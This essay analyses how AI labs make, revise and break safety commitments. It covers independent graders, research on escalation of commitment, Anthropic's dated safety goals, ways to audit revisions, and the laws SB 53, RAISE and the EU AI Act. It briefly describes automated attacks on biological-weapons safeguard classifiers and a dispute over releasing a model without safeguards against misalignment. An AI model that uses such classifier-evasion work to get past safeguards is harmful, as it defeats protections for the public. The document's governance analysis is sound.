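In a post on commitments, AI Lab Watch recommends that labs distinguish their plans from their binding commitments. This would change some entries in the table. For example, if OpenAI had called its 20% pledge a plan, failing to deliver would have been a disappointment rather than a breach, though the announcement would also have impressed fewer people.

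### Who grades the labs, and against what?

Several of the graders campaign for stricter control of AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its graders share its concerns. One grader, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose strategy chief later attacked Anthropic's record.

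The institute's views also affect what it measures. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. This is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

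Companies are no better than outside researchers at judging whether they have kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for information that companies shared beyond what they published.

The graders' politics probably don't determine how the companies rank. Wang and colleagues used a fixed list of yes-or-no questions and also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta. But all the graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that writes a lot about safety will tend to get good grades from all of them, whether or not it is more careful.

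A more serious problem is that none of these studies has a proper comparison group, so they cannot show whether promising made a difference. Wang and colleagues searched for anything companies had done since the start of 2023, but companies made the first commitments only in July, so a company could earn a point for something it did before promising to.

Two of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* did not sign the Seoul commitments, which allows a rough comparison with those that did. The seven signatories score 1.45 on average and the other two 0.67. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so at least some of the more careful companies signed because they were already doing what the text required. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed but never published a framework, average 0.61, slightly less than the two non-signatories. This comparison is also shaky,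 because both non-signatories are Chinese and work under different laws.

The best evidence that a promise changed anything is that many companies published new frameworks in early 2025, around the Paris deadline, and almost none did in the six months after May. New legal requirements and customer demand would not explain this timing, though they might have led a few of those companies to publish anyway.

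## What makes a revision easier to check?

Several companies published safety frameworks because of the Paris deadline, but the deadline could not make them revise those frameworks openly afterwards or give up a bad launch date in time. Management researchers have spent decades on part of this problem, looking for ways to get people to drop a failing plan.

### Ways to stop escalation

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had people choose a product to back, showed them that it was doing badly, and let them decide how much more to spend on it. They reported that people spent less if they had minimum targets to meet, if failure threatened them less, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision. People who expected others to judge the results tended to spend more, perhaps because only a recovery could vindicate them.

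The finding about judging people did not replicate. FORRT lists a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They also found none in a second attempt with a larger sample and a stronger version of the treatment. They did not retest the other two techniques.

Bringing in a different decision-maker has somewhat better support. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested two common recommendations in a working organisation. They found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decision, but no support for reducing the risk of failure.

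*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives tended to stick with failing new products. Giving them better information or asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch made little difference. Committing them in advance to a ready-made rule helped more, as did letting somebody new decide whether to stop. New decision-makers did slightly better than the ready-made rule, but neither method removed the bias completely.

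Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed 42 auditors for *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, asking about twelve factors that might help companies rescue whole projects. No factor worked every time. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants started the change, and the company then managed its resources better or changed how much it spent. Because the interviewees were auditors, they may have overrated the role of auditors.

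*Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998), which draws on the same round of interviews, reports that many auditors kept quiet about troubled projects. One said that speaking up would probably be "career suicide". Senior managers frequently ignored those who did speak up. One audit manager persuaded a company's board to cancel a system that could have crashed its core business, but another auditor had never seen an internal audit report stop a project.

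### What a lab could borrow

Most of these techniques make any commitment easier to abandon. That is useful for a launch date, but it can weaken a safety promise.

| Technique | Applied to a launch date | Applied to a safety promise |
|---|---|---|
| New decision-maker | Someone with no stake in the date decides whether to launch | Someone with no attachment to the promise may drop it |
| Limit fixed in advance by someone else | The launch moves if a listed test is unfinished a week before | The promise becomes harder to loosen |
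| Judging staff by their process | Nobody loses a bonus over a well-reasoned delay | Managers can defend a dangerous release by showing that they followed the steps |
| Making failure less threatening | Managers can postpone without damaging their careers | Breaking the promise costs the lab less |

Only the fixed limit helps in both columns, and a safety framework is supposed to be a fixed limit. But labs write their own frameworks, so these are more like the self-written stopping rules that did little to help the executives. Going by the research on public spending limits, publishing a framework probably makes it somewhat stronger than those rules. A limit set by an outside body would be closer to the version that worked.

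### Anthropic's dated goals

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it began publishing safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes them as a forcing function, meaning a public target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. The goals are not binding. Anthropic says it will try not to make them less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but it can still change them for other reasons.

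For many of the goals, Anthropic also states how confident it is of succeeding. It decides for itself whether it has met a goal, logs the result, and moves the old wording to its *Previous goals* archive. The public roadmap has redactions, but all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the complete version.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
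|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; on 5 May Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed on 5 May to 30 September; "broadly" achieved by then |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed on time and renamed |
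| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Measures to uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards that match human attackers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Still open on 19 October |
| Central records and monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open on 19 October |
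| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Still open; expanded on 19 October |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators inside labs | 15 December 2026 | Added on 19 October |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added on 19 October |

The automated attacks are the clearest success. Anthropic compared its automated system with people who had tried to get past its biological weapons classifiers for a reward. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. In February, Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding. However, the original goal also covered chemical weapons, which this comparison left out. Anthropic also declared success before publishing the details outsiders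 would need to check the claim.

Anthropic did less well on its goal about Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It kept the public text up to date and assessed its models against it, but admitted that it had tested its arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than intended. It also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and ended the routine checks.

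Dropping a check that finds nothing is sensible if the check would have detected a real problem. Anthropic could test this by planting known violations in the data and counting how many the check flags. As with its late tests in 2024, Anthropic admitted the shortfall only when it removed the goal, 18 days after the target date. Still, disclosing the shortfall at all suggests that Anthropic wasn't only trying to look good.

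Anthropic postponed the mock research environment ten days before it was due. It said it wanted the staff to work on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. That makes it an honest revision. But it also shows that the aim about execution rules out little, because a company short of engineers can nearly always say it chose to use them elsewhere.

The postponed project also shows why a lab might keep a goal it has begun to doubt. By May, early discussions had left Anthropic sceptical that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within a year or two. It finished the first phase anyway, and by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic had committed only to an inventory and a rough cost analysis, so it risked little by continuing despite the bad news.

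On 10 July, Anthropic made a less obvious change, which it called a clarification. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates, and now promised to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic adopted a new version on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the original deadline would be 30 May and the new one 30 August. Someone who read only the log would learn that the rule had changed, but would have to work out that it had become looser.

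The archive makes such comparisons possible, but it is incomplete. It lacks the earlier version of the security goal that Anthropic expanded in October. Saved copies can fill some of the gaps. For example, Anthropic reported in July that it had mistakenly given the postponed project's date as 15 September, and a saved copy of the May version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* contains that error.

Some of the goals are easy to check mainly because they are hard to fail. For example, Anthropic can meet its goal on the pace of AI development by either publishing a proposal or explaining why it has not. Other goals depend on words that are open to interpretation, such as "thoroughly" or "a strong majority", so it matters much more that Anthropic grades itself on them.

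A lab might also meet every date and still be late, if its models improve faster than it expected. Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals by the time its models could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Three weeks earlier, its central monitoring and automated investigations were still unfinished.

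### What would each kind of check reveal?

A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion in a text, would have exposed some of the quietest changes described earlier, such as OpenAI's removal of monthly reports to its board and Anthropic's broader exception for careless rivals. Anyone can make a redline if a lab keeps its old versions online. But after a complete rewrite, like OpenAI's in 2025, nearly the whole document would be marked, and readers would have to find the important changes themselves.

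A good changelog lists each changed commitment and says whether it became stricter or looser. Readers can then check the redline, which marks every change to the text, for anything the lab left out of the changelog. Neither document shows whether staff carried out the commitments.

An annual procedural review compares what staff did with what the policy required, so it can catch a test that finished three days late or a report that nobody wrote. It would not establish whether the rules were adequate, and a lab could make a clean result more likely by loosening them beforehand.

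Outside reviewers of a Risk Report check whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion. METR's criticism of Anthropic's first report on automated research shows that reviewers can publicly disagree with the company. But readers still have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The reviewers' independence also matters, as does whether the company can choose friendlier ones next time.

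Reports from staff are the most likely to reveal motive, because employees may know what testers advised before a decision. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, extends whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This should reduce the fear that silenced many of Keil's auditors, but it cannot make managers listen. A report to someone outside the chain of command would at least leave a dated record. If one of GPT-4o's testers had filed such a report during the single week of testing, it would be far better evidence than an anonymous quotation two months later.

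All of these checks are more useful before the change takes effect. A lab could promise 30 days' notice before it loosens a rule, except in emergencies, when it would announce the change the same day. Critics would then have time to object while the old rule still applied.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also update the published framework at least once a year and whenever they materially change it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

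The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the legally binding AI Act. The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act. Meta refused to sign the code.

| Rules | Dates | When a company revises its framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
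| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | It must publish material changes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Signatories must give the EU's AI Office the new text and a changelog explaining how and why it changed | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

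The EU's changelog requirement partly addresses Zhu's objection to justifications that omit some of the changes. However, only regulators are sure to receive the full text, and the public may see just a summary. The penalties also differ. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, an EU fine could be up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover, while a $1 million fine would be about 0.01%.

### Is the voluntary policy still free to change?

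These duties apply to the document a company designates as its legal framework. Since Anthropic keeps its RSP separate from the framework it wrote for California, it can probably rewrite the RSP without triggering the 30-day rule. It has voluntarily explained most of its RSP revisions. OpenAI's position is less clear because its legal document refers to the Preparedness Framework.

A company that keeps its voluntary policy in a separate document can still break the law by misleading people about what it is doing. In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, although the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone,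 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He asked the court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major lab had identified.

If the state wins its deception claim, labs will have a reason to keep their voluntary policies accurate, as well as the ones the law requires. But the ruling would not necessarily stop a lab from weakening a policy if the lab was honest about the new version.

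### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI read the safeguards as necessary only for models with long-range autonomy. It said that indirect tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had indicated that the model lacked this autonomy.

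The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The second argument is stronger because it holds whichever reading is correct. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the report it published with the model, so nobody outside the company could object before the release.

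The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, no finding or fine had become public. This does not clear OpenAI, since the state may be investigating or may have decided that the case was not worth pursuing. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat an ambiguous promise. If courts give companies the benefit of the doubt, companies will have even more reason to word their promises vaguely.

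### Do penalties make labs promise less?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires very little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Anthropic's thin legal framework may be an early sign that labs will respond by promising very little, though a company might keep a legal document short because regulators need less detail than researchers do.

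The fines alone should have little effect. Suppose a lab is considering promising outside testers 20 business days with each model, and thinks there is a 30% chance it will break the promise once. At $1 million per violation, the expected fine is $300,000, which is trivial compared with the value of a launch. The larger danger is that officials and private plaintiffs could cite the broken promise in a bigger case, such as one seeking the lab's profits. Company lawyers have good reason to worry about that, so the objection is stronger than it would be if fines were the only risk.

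If the penalties were removed, labs could again make detailed promises and drop them with few consequences. A narrow promise that a lab keeps may also be more useful than a generous one it breaks, because customers and governments can rely on it.

Lawmakers could instead set a minimum for what labs promise by requiring every framework to answer certain questions, such as how many days outsiders will have to test a model, which results would stop a release, and who can overrule the testers. Rules that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date, as Anthropic found with the placeholder tasks in its first policy. Labs could still give weak answers, but they could not leave the questions blank, and anyone comparing two versions would see immediately if the testing period had fallen from 20 days to five.
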